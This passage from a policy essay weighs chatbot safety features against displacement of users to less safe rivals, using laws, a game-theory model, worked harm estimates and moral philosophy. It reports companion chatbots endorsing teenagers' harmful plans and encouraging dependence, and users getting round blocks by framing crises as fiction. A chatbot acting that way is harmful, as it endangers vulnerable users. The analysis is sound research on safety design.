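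Constantin reports that in August OpenAI paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. It also began requiring monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to train its most capable models. A rival that skips such monitoring can do about a fifth more training on the same computers. If customers don't notice the difference in safety, the rival will have an advantage.

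### Duties that cover every provider

A safety requirement that also applies to rivals changes this calculation because the careful company no longer bears the cost alone. It can also reduce relative harm among people who switch, even if the displacement share stays the same, because the product they switch to has to become safer too.

A minimum standard would require little of the safest company and a great deal of the least safe, so users would have less to gain by switching. It could help most where products differ most, as they did when Steel and colleagues tested four chatbots against a proposed Canadian law.

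California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that offer companion chatbots in the state must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue.

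The duty to refer users in crisis to help addresses a gap between products, since Character.AI did this in 2025 but Chai and Nomi did not. If Chai and Nomi had to do the same, a Californian teenager who left Character.AI for either one would keep that protection. The rules for minors are weaker because they depend on the company knowing the user's age. A company that never asks may avoid them, and a teenager who fails an age check elsewhere is likely to choose a service where nobody asks.

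Australia's industry codes go further, requiring companion chatbot services since March 2026 to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm, using age checks where necessary. The codes are separate from the country's under-16 rule for social media. When services cut back or withdraw, as Chai and Chub AI did in Australia, users have fewer obvious alternatives, though they can still reach some of these services through a VPN.

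Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other, but some chatbots do neither. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. Most of the harm described in the cases on companion chatbots involves legal content, such as messages in which a character encourages a teenager to depend on it, so duties limited to illegal content would not address much of that harm.

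Providers can ignore a rule that applies to all of them. XVideos and XNXX ignored the American age-check laws, and most of Ofcom's fines were still unpaid in October 2026. If only careful companies comply, the rule works like a safety feature on their products alone. Whether it reduces total harm then depends on how many people switch and what they find elsewhere. Search engines, app stores, payment companies and web hosts can make services that don't comply harder to reach, even when a regulator can't collect a fine.

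Companies with the same legal duty can also provide different levels of safety. California's separate law on the most advanced models requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI (2026) published a document for this purpose in May, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. But Anterola and colleagues point out that the law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, not for falling below a shared minimum. A company that promises less therefore has fewer commitments it can be penalised for breaking.

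### How a weak rule can backfire

Many AI products involve at least two companies. One creates a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, as Character.AI now does with open-weight models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies.

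The regulator announces the minimum first. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue. The creator chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist decides whether to make it safer still. In the simplest version of the game, safety is the only quality that matters and customers pay more for it. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

creator's profit = creator's share × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²

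specialist's profit = specialist's share × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

Here b₀ is the safety of the creator's model, b₁ is the safety of the finished product, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ are the two companies' costs.

An example with invented numbers shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose r is 4, both costs are 1, and the companies split the revenue equally, so that each earns 2 for every unit of safety in the finished product. Without regulation, each company adds one unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company makes a profit of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

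Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 1.6, which is below its current level. The creator can then contribute nothing to safety, because the specialist will still have to reach 1.6. The specialist accepts this because a small profit is better than none. The creator saves its own costs and earns 3.2 instead of 3, while the safety of the finished product falls from 2 to 1.6.

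| Minimum safety level | Creator's model | Finished product | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.6 for the specialist only | 0 | 1.6 | 3.20 | 0.64 |
| 1.1 for the creator, 2.2 for the specialist | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

The last row shows how regulation can leave both companies better off. Each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the revenue, so without a rule both add too little. Setting a minimum level for each company requires both to add slightly more, and both profit from the safer product.

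In this example, a minimum for the specialist alone backfires if it is between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, the creator earns more by continuing to invest. Above 2, the product becomes safer than it was without regulation, although the specialist bears most of the cost. Laufer and colleagues find that the same effect occurs in a wide range of settings, provided that without regulation the creator would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit. In one of their examples with three specialists, a minimum for the specialists alone made two of their products less safe. Adding a minimum for the creator prevented this.

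The model assumes that everyone obeys the rule, that a single number can describe safety, and that there is only one creator. In practice, a specialist could switch to another creator if its current one cut back on safety, which would discourage the current one from cutting back. A creator with many customers would also risk losing those who still wanted a safer model. And the bargaining doesn't fit an app built on a free open-weight model, whose creator may receive none of the app's revenue.

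Users don't switch products in this model either, so it doesn't measure displacement. It describes another way a safety rule can fail, in which safety work shifts from one company to another and less of it gets done. California's two laws leave some room for this. The companion chatbot law applies to companies that offer chatbots to the public, and the law on advanced models covers catastrophic risks. A company that only supplies the model behind a companion app appears to have no matching duty under either law to make that model respond safely to a suicidal teenager.

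## Weighing displacement against safer defaults

People reacted so differently to the restrictions in these cases that no single displacement share could describe them all. The table compares the cases that have some evidence on what people did next. It leaves out AI developers' safety frameworks because nobody has measured how users respond when a company applies one. The ratings for persistence, ease of switching and evidence are judgements.

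| Case | Type of feature | Persistence of demand | Ease of switching | Relative harm at the destination | Measured result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Hard block | High for attached users | Easy | Probably above 1 at uncensored apps, below 1 at general assistants | Some moved, share unknown | Weak |
| ChatGPT changes its crisis answers | Safer default | Varies | Easy | Below 1 to well above 1 | Answers improved, switching unknown | Good on answers only |
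| X restricts Grok's image edits | Hard block on one use | Low for most | Easy | Unclear | Requests fell from 15,000 to 500 a day | Good on X, weak elsewhere |
| Pornhub deletes unverified videos | Safer default | High | Very easy | Probably above 1 at fringe sites | Visits fell 41%, rivals grew | Moderate |
| Pornhub blocks US states | Hard block | High for heavy users | Very easy | About 1 for viewers | 21% moved, 21% stopped, 59% got round the block | Strong for adults |
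| Australia bars under-16s from accounts | Hard block, weakly enforced | High | Easy | Unknown | Use fell from 86% to 82% | Weak on displacement |
| Reddit bans a suicide community | Hard block | High | Hard until a new site opened | Probably above 1 | New forum grew, share unknown | Weak |
| Reddit bans r/fatpeoplehate | Hard block | Low | Moderate | Probably above 1 | 4% left for Voat, 15% used both | Moderate |
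| Parler goes offline | Hard block | High | Easy | Unknown | Rivals replaced almost all visits | Moderate |
| Google blocks searches for abuse material | Hard block with a warning | Low for many | Easy to rival engines, harder to Tor | Unknown | Searches fell 67%, no rise on Yandex | Moderate |
| Britain removes the poison from gas | Safer default | Often brief | Moderate | Probably below 1 | Suicides fell 35% in England and Wales | Strong, less clear in Scotland |
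| Cities put barriers on bridges | Hard block | Often brief | Easy | About 1 | Deaths on site fell 84%, little change nearby | Strong |
| Purdue reformulates OxyContin | Safer default for patients, nearly a block for misusers | High | Moderate | Roughly 1 to 3 | Overdose deaths did not fall | Strong |

The persistence of demand best explains the results for online communities, as well as for suicide and opioids. Most members of r/fatpeoplehate could apparently do without it, while Parler's users soon turned to similar networks.

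How easily people can switch is a weaker guide to whether they will than the displacement argument implies. A second bridge, a Russian search engine and a nudify site were all easy to access, yet few people seem to have used them as replacements. The outcome also depends on whether the nearest substitutes changed too, as they did when Britain's household gas became less toxic but not when OxyContin was reformulated.

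Several cases don't fit this pattern neatly. Pornhub's heaviest users presumably want pornography every week, but only 21% of the affected time moved to other sites, and most of it stayed on the blocked ones. Persistent demand therefore predicts that use will continue, but not whether people will switch products or get round the restriction. The Trump community on Reddit had committed members and a ready-made replacement site, but only about half as many people posted after the move.

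### An estimate for suicidal conversations

This estimate compares two ways a company could handle 1,000 conversations in which a user of a general assistant like ChatGPT is in suicidal distress. The assistant can give safer answers and keep talking (a safer default), or it can end every such conversation (a hard block). Nobody has measured all the numbers needed for the comparison, so some come from other settings and the rest are made up. The unit of harm is one harmful flag in the simulated crisis conversations that Liao and colleagues ran.

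| Input | Assumed value | Basis for the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per conversation after the change (h1) | 2.1 | GPT-5.5's score in Liao and colleagues |
| Harm before the change (h) | 6.0 | 2.1 ÷ 0.35, from the 65% drop in poor answers estimated by OpenAI |
| Harm at the destination (h2) | 15.1 | Average for companion apps in Liao and colleagues |
| Harm to someone who stops (h0) | 0 | Simplification, with no source |
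| Low displacement share | 5% | Invented |
| Middle displacement share | 21% | Adult-site panel of Brown and colleagues |
| High displacement share | 50% | Invented |

The harm before the change has to be estimated, because Liao and colleagues tested ChatGPT only in 2026, after OpenAI had improved it. If the improvement removed 65% of the harm, the remaining 2.1 flags are 35% of the original number, which was 6.0. This assumes that flags fell by the same proportion as OpenAI's own measure and that GPT-5.5 is about as safe as the version OpenAI released in October 2025. If GPT-5.5 is safer, the original number was higher than 6.0.

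With these figures, the relative harm of a companion app is 15.1 ÷ 6.0, or about 2.5. For simplicity, we assume that everyone who doesn't switch apps keeps chatting under the safer default and stops under the hard block. Before either change, the 1,000 conversations produce 6,000 flags.

| Displacement share | Safer default: change in flags | Hard block: change in flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3,250 (−54%) | −5,245 (−87%) |
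| 21% | −1,170 (−20%) | −2,829 (−47%) |
| 50% | +2,600 (+43%) | +1,550 (+26%) |

For example, at 21% the safer default saves 3.9 flags in each of the 790 conversations that stay and adds 9.1 in each of the 210 that move. The break-even shares are:

safer default: (h − h1) / (h2 − h1) = 3.9 / 13.0 = 30%

hard block: (h − h0) / (h2 − h0) = 6.0 / 15.1 = 40%

The hard block looks better in every row only because the estimate counts no harm to a suicidal person who loses the conversation. If losing it does as much harm as a safer conversation would (2.1), the two columns become identical. If losing it does more harm, the safer default does less harm overall at every displacement share.

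The two features are also unlikely to drive away the same share of people. If the safer default displaces 5% of people and the block displaces 21%, the default cuts harm by 54% and the block by 47%. The block would have to displace less than about 18% to cut harm more than the default does.

The block looks even worse once circumvention is included. The estimate assumes that everyone who didn't move stopped, but in the adult-site panel, 21% moved and another 59% continued on the blocked sites. If the 1,000 conversations split the same way, 590 would continue at the old level of harm, perhaps because users present their own crisis as fiction. About 205 would stop and 205 would move, and total harm would rise by about 11%. The same borrowed displacement share can therefore make the block look good or bad, depending on what the other 79% do.

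### Why the baseline must be the old product

Several of the conclusions reverse if the starting harm is 2.1, the only score anyone measured for ChatGPT on this test.

| | Correct baseline (6.0) | Later, safer figure (2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative harm of companion apps | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| Safer default, 5% move | −54% | +31% |
| Safer default, 21% move | −20% | +130% |
| Hard block, 21% move | −47% | +51% |
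| Break-even share, safer default | 30% | 0% |
| Break-even share, hard block | 40% | 14% |

When h and h1 are both 2.1, people who stay appear to gain nothing. The starting point already includes the feature's benefit, so the calculation adds only the harm to people who leave. A company that improved its answers further would get a worse result, because the gap between its product and its rivals' would be wider.

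The 2.1 figure is still the right starting point for assessing a further safety feature added to GPT-5.5 and for estimating what a user risks by leaving ChatGPT now.

### How much the borrowed numbers matter

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) avoids the baseline problem because its data analysis ran from March to July 2025, before OpenAI's main update. One researcher played teenagers facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use in conversations with 25 chatbots. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot produced each one.

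| What the chatbot did | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a fully appropriate response | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more help | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

Companion chatbots fell short of a fully appropriate response in 78% of conversations and general assistants in 17%, a ratio of 4.7. This ratio is uncertain because the 17% represents only five conversations, and two thirds of the scenarios did not involve suicide.

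*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* gives a lower ratio of 2.3, but it compares companion bots with therapy bots rather than with general assistants. In that pilot study, two companion bots endorsed 58% of the harmful plans that fictional teenagers proposed, and eight therapy bots endorsed 25%.

People who leave ChatGPT may also choose another general assistant. In the study by Liao and colleagues, Grok, Gemini and Claude averaged 6.0 flags, the same as the reconstructed figure for the old ChatGPT.

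| Destination and source of the ratio | Relative harm | Break-even, safer default | Break-even, hard block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other general assistants, Liao and colleagues | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Companion apps, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots* | 2.3 | 33% | 43% |
| Companion apps, Liao and colleagues | 2.5 | 30% | 40% |
| Companion apps, Brewster and colleagues | 4.7 | 15% | 21% |

If users who leave spread evenly across the other three assistants, neither feature can raise the total number of flags. In the worst row, the safer default still reduces harm as long as fewer than 15% of conversations move. This break-even share also depends on the size of the improvement. If OpenAI's changes cut harm by 52%, as in its clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o, the break-even shares using Liao and colleagues' companion score would be about 18% and 29%.

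All these ratios come from simulated users. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of real ones, in which 14.7% of 3,466 American adolescents said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That percentage covers all chatbots together, so it can't show how much riskier one product is than another.

### What the formula leaves out

The estimate assumes the company can identify people in suicidal distress without error. OpenAI says catching a useful share of such conversations means accepting some false alarms, because the conversations are so rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 0.15% of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and almost 10,000 by mistake. A hard block would then stop the harmless conversations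 of more than seven people, who might include a novelist or a nurse, for each person it was meant for. With a safer default, a user flagged by mistake would usually just get a more cautious reply.

A person who leaves may also lose the chance of having a crisis noticed. In Liao and colleagues' tests with fictional users who were thinking about suicide but had no plan, general assistants gave a referral to crisis help in 82.9% of conversations, compared with 5.4% for companion apps. At those rates, if 1,000 such conversations moved from general assistants to companion apps, about 775 fewer would include a referral. People who stop talking to chatbots altogether wouldn't get a referral from one either.

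Users who don't switch may benefit in other ways. Axios reported that OpenAI was making emergency services easier to reach and letting people add trusted contacts. OpenAI was also researching how ChatGPT could respond to suicidal intent that a user had expressed in an earlier chat. A new product would lack that history. But nobody has shown how often a chatbot's referral leads to a call or prevents a death, so we don't know how much protection users lose by switching.

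Rival companies may also respond to a safety feature by copying it. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of research, reports that newer chatbots handle explicit suicidal statements from simulated teenagers much better than earlier versions did. Copying could explain this improvement, but so could lawsuits or better models. Any copying has been uneven. In Brewster and colleagues' sample, all ten general assistants had a policy on self-harm content, compared with seven of the 15 companion services.

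There are also signs that a less careful product can prosper. Liao and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Grok gained US market share during the backlash over its sexualised images. This doesn't show that people chose Grok for its weaker safeguards, since it also had many other features and a lot of publicity.

These reactions could matter more than displacement because they affect everyone who already uses the rival. Suppose a companion app has 1,000 crisis conversations of its own, averaging 15.1 flags each. If it copies enough of the safety feature to cut those flags by 10%, it removes 1,510. In the estimate, the 5% of users who moved there added 455. If the app instead became 10% more harmful to attract users who dislike safeguards, it would add 1,510 flags.

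### The moral argument from replaceability

A company that concluded most of its users would get the same dangerous answer elsewhere might argue that it does nothing wrong by continuing to provide it. Philosophers call this the problem of replaceability. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (the Polish translation of the 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*), Glover (2003) considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because someone else would otherwise take it.

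Glover takes the argument seriously because he thinks consequences should decide such cases. MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, adds that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference. If a restriction would leave the same people facing the same harm, that is a reason to spend the effort on something more useful.

Glover separates the argument that someone else would do the harm anyway from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take all the food. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. So a company can't dismiss its chatbot's answers as one small influence among many if those influences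 add up. But the example doesn't refute a company that says a rival would supply exactly the same answer.

Glover counters that claim by pointing to side effects. A scientist who refuses the job on principle may influence colleagues and can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Similarly, a company that adopts a safeguard shows regulators and rivals that the safeguard is workable. Glover admits that side effects won't always be strong enough to justify refusing. A scientist with little influence and a family to support might do more good by accepting the job and working slowly.

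Some philosophers reply that it matters who does the harm, even if the total stays the same. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007) discusses an arms dealer who argues that other dealers would make the sales anyway. The dealer must still answer for their own sales, and can justify them by pointing to other dealers only if the aim is to prevent those dealers' sales. Most dealers sell for the money. By this standard, a company could cite worse rivals only if it kept its old answers to keep users away from those rivals, and not for the subscription revenue.

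Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, argues that a platform can be complicit in wrongs simply by providing a space where it can foresee that users will commit them. To avoid complicity, it must take reasonable steps to reduce those wrongs. Howard is writing about users' posts, but a chatbot's company can even less easily blame someone else, because its own product writes the harmful reply.

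The usual reply is that users may be harmed so that the company can avoid taking part in wrongdoing. Glover warns against putting one's own moral purity ahead of the people affected, and against confusing a judgement of someone's character with a judgement of what they should do. A bad motive may make a company blameworthy without making its rival's product safer. Howard's account leaves room for this concern, because the burdens that make a step unreasonable include those on the public. Foreseeable displacement can therefore count against a particular hard block, but the company would still have to look for a better measure.

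A company rarely knows what its users will do after a change. No one has measured the displacement share for a safer default in a chatbot, and a company that earns money from the old product has a motive to overestimate it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, describes the related worry that people would rationalise terrible behaviour by falsely claiming that it makes no difference.

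A company must act on some estimate of displacement, even an uncertain one. In the worked example, harm rises in a straight line with the displacement share, so only the expected share matters. A company that thought 5% and 50% equally likely would expect 27.5%, just below the safer default's break-even of 30%. To reject the default because of displacement, it would need evidence that better crisis answers drive away about three users in ten, and nothing in the research so far suggests a figure that high.

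A company has special duties to its own users because it has a relationship with them that it doesn't have with other companies' users. It invites them to confide in its product, and it may promise parents an alert if their child is in crisis. On Gardner's account of promises, other people can help someone keep a promise but can't keep it for them. If a company promises an alert and fails to send one, it has let that parent down, however badly a rival would have behaved.

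This reply also complicates the case for hard blocks. The people who leave because of a block were the company's users too, and some may depend on the product because the company designed it to be compelling. The company's duty to them doesn't end when they close their accounts, so it has a reason to care where they go and to help them leave safely if it can't let them stay.

### Design choices the evidence favours

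A safer default is usually better for someone in crisis. The chatbot should withhold dangerous details, ask about immediate danger, offer help and keep talking.

Hard blocks make more sense where users lose little by being stopped and many of them are acting on impulse. Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material fit that description. Nobody loses anything worth protecting when a chatbot refuses to undress a stranger in a photo, and the refusal helps the victim even if a few determined users go elsewhere.

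If a company blocks a group that relies on its product, phasing out access more slowly than Character.AI did should help. During that time, the company could offer a way to save stories and characters, support for users who are struggling, and an introduction to services safe for their age, so they don't have to rely on strangers' recommendations.

Companies should also avoid rewarding users for getting around safety features. Character.AI, for example, gave looser filters to teenagers who claimed to be adults. Basing protections on what users say in conversation, as well as their stated age, would reduce this problem.

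### How a company could measure displacement

A company should record the level of harm before it launches a feature. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its methods keep changing. Keeping the old model and running both versions through the same test would solve this problem, and would have made the reconstruction of 6.0 unnecessary.

The company could then launch the feature in different regions in a random order. Random timing is easier to defend than permanently withholding a safeguard from a control group, especially when the company needs a gradual launch anyway. If crisis conversations fell in the regions with the feature but not in the others, the company could use the difference to measure how much use had left the product. As with Pornhub, internet addresses would not reliably show where people live.

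It would also need a volunteer panel, like the one proposed earlier for Character.AI's teenagers, to distinguish people who stopped from people who switched to another product. An independent research group could run the panel without logging what anyone wrote. About 400 affected people would be enough to estimate a displacement share of 21% to within four percentage points.

The hard part is finding those 400 people. If 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a random panel would need about 267,000 ChatGPT users to include 400 of them. It would be more practical to invite people after a flagged conversation, once the immediate danger had passed, with clinicians overseeing the study. Researchers would also have to confirm who had been in distress, because with the imperfect detector described earlier, only about one in eight flagged people would belong in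 the study, and the behaviour of the other seven would dominate the result.

The researchers could estimate relative harm by running the same simulated conversations on every product the volunteers moved to and weighting each score by the time volunteers spent on that product. In a follow-up survey, they could ask people who had stopped whether they had found other help, felt relieved or had nobody to talk to.

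Several companies already look for suicidal conversations, and they could learn more by pooling their totals. Each could send an independent body its weekly count for each region. If one company introduced a new feature in randomly chosen regions and its rivals' counts rose only there, the rise would be direct evidence of displacement, obtained without tracking anyone between apps. The totals would omit services that refused to take part and open-weight models that people run on their own computers, so the volunteer panel would still have to cover those.
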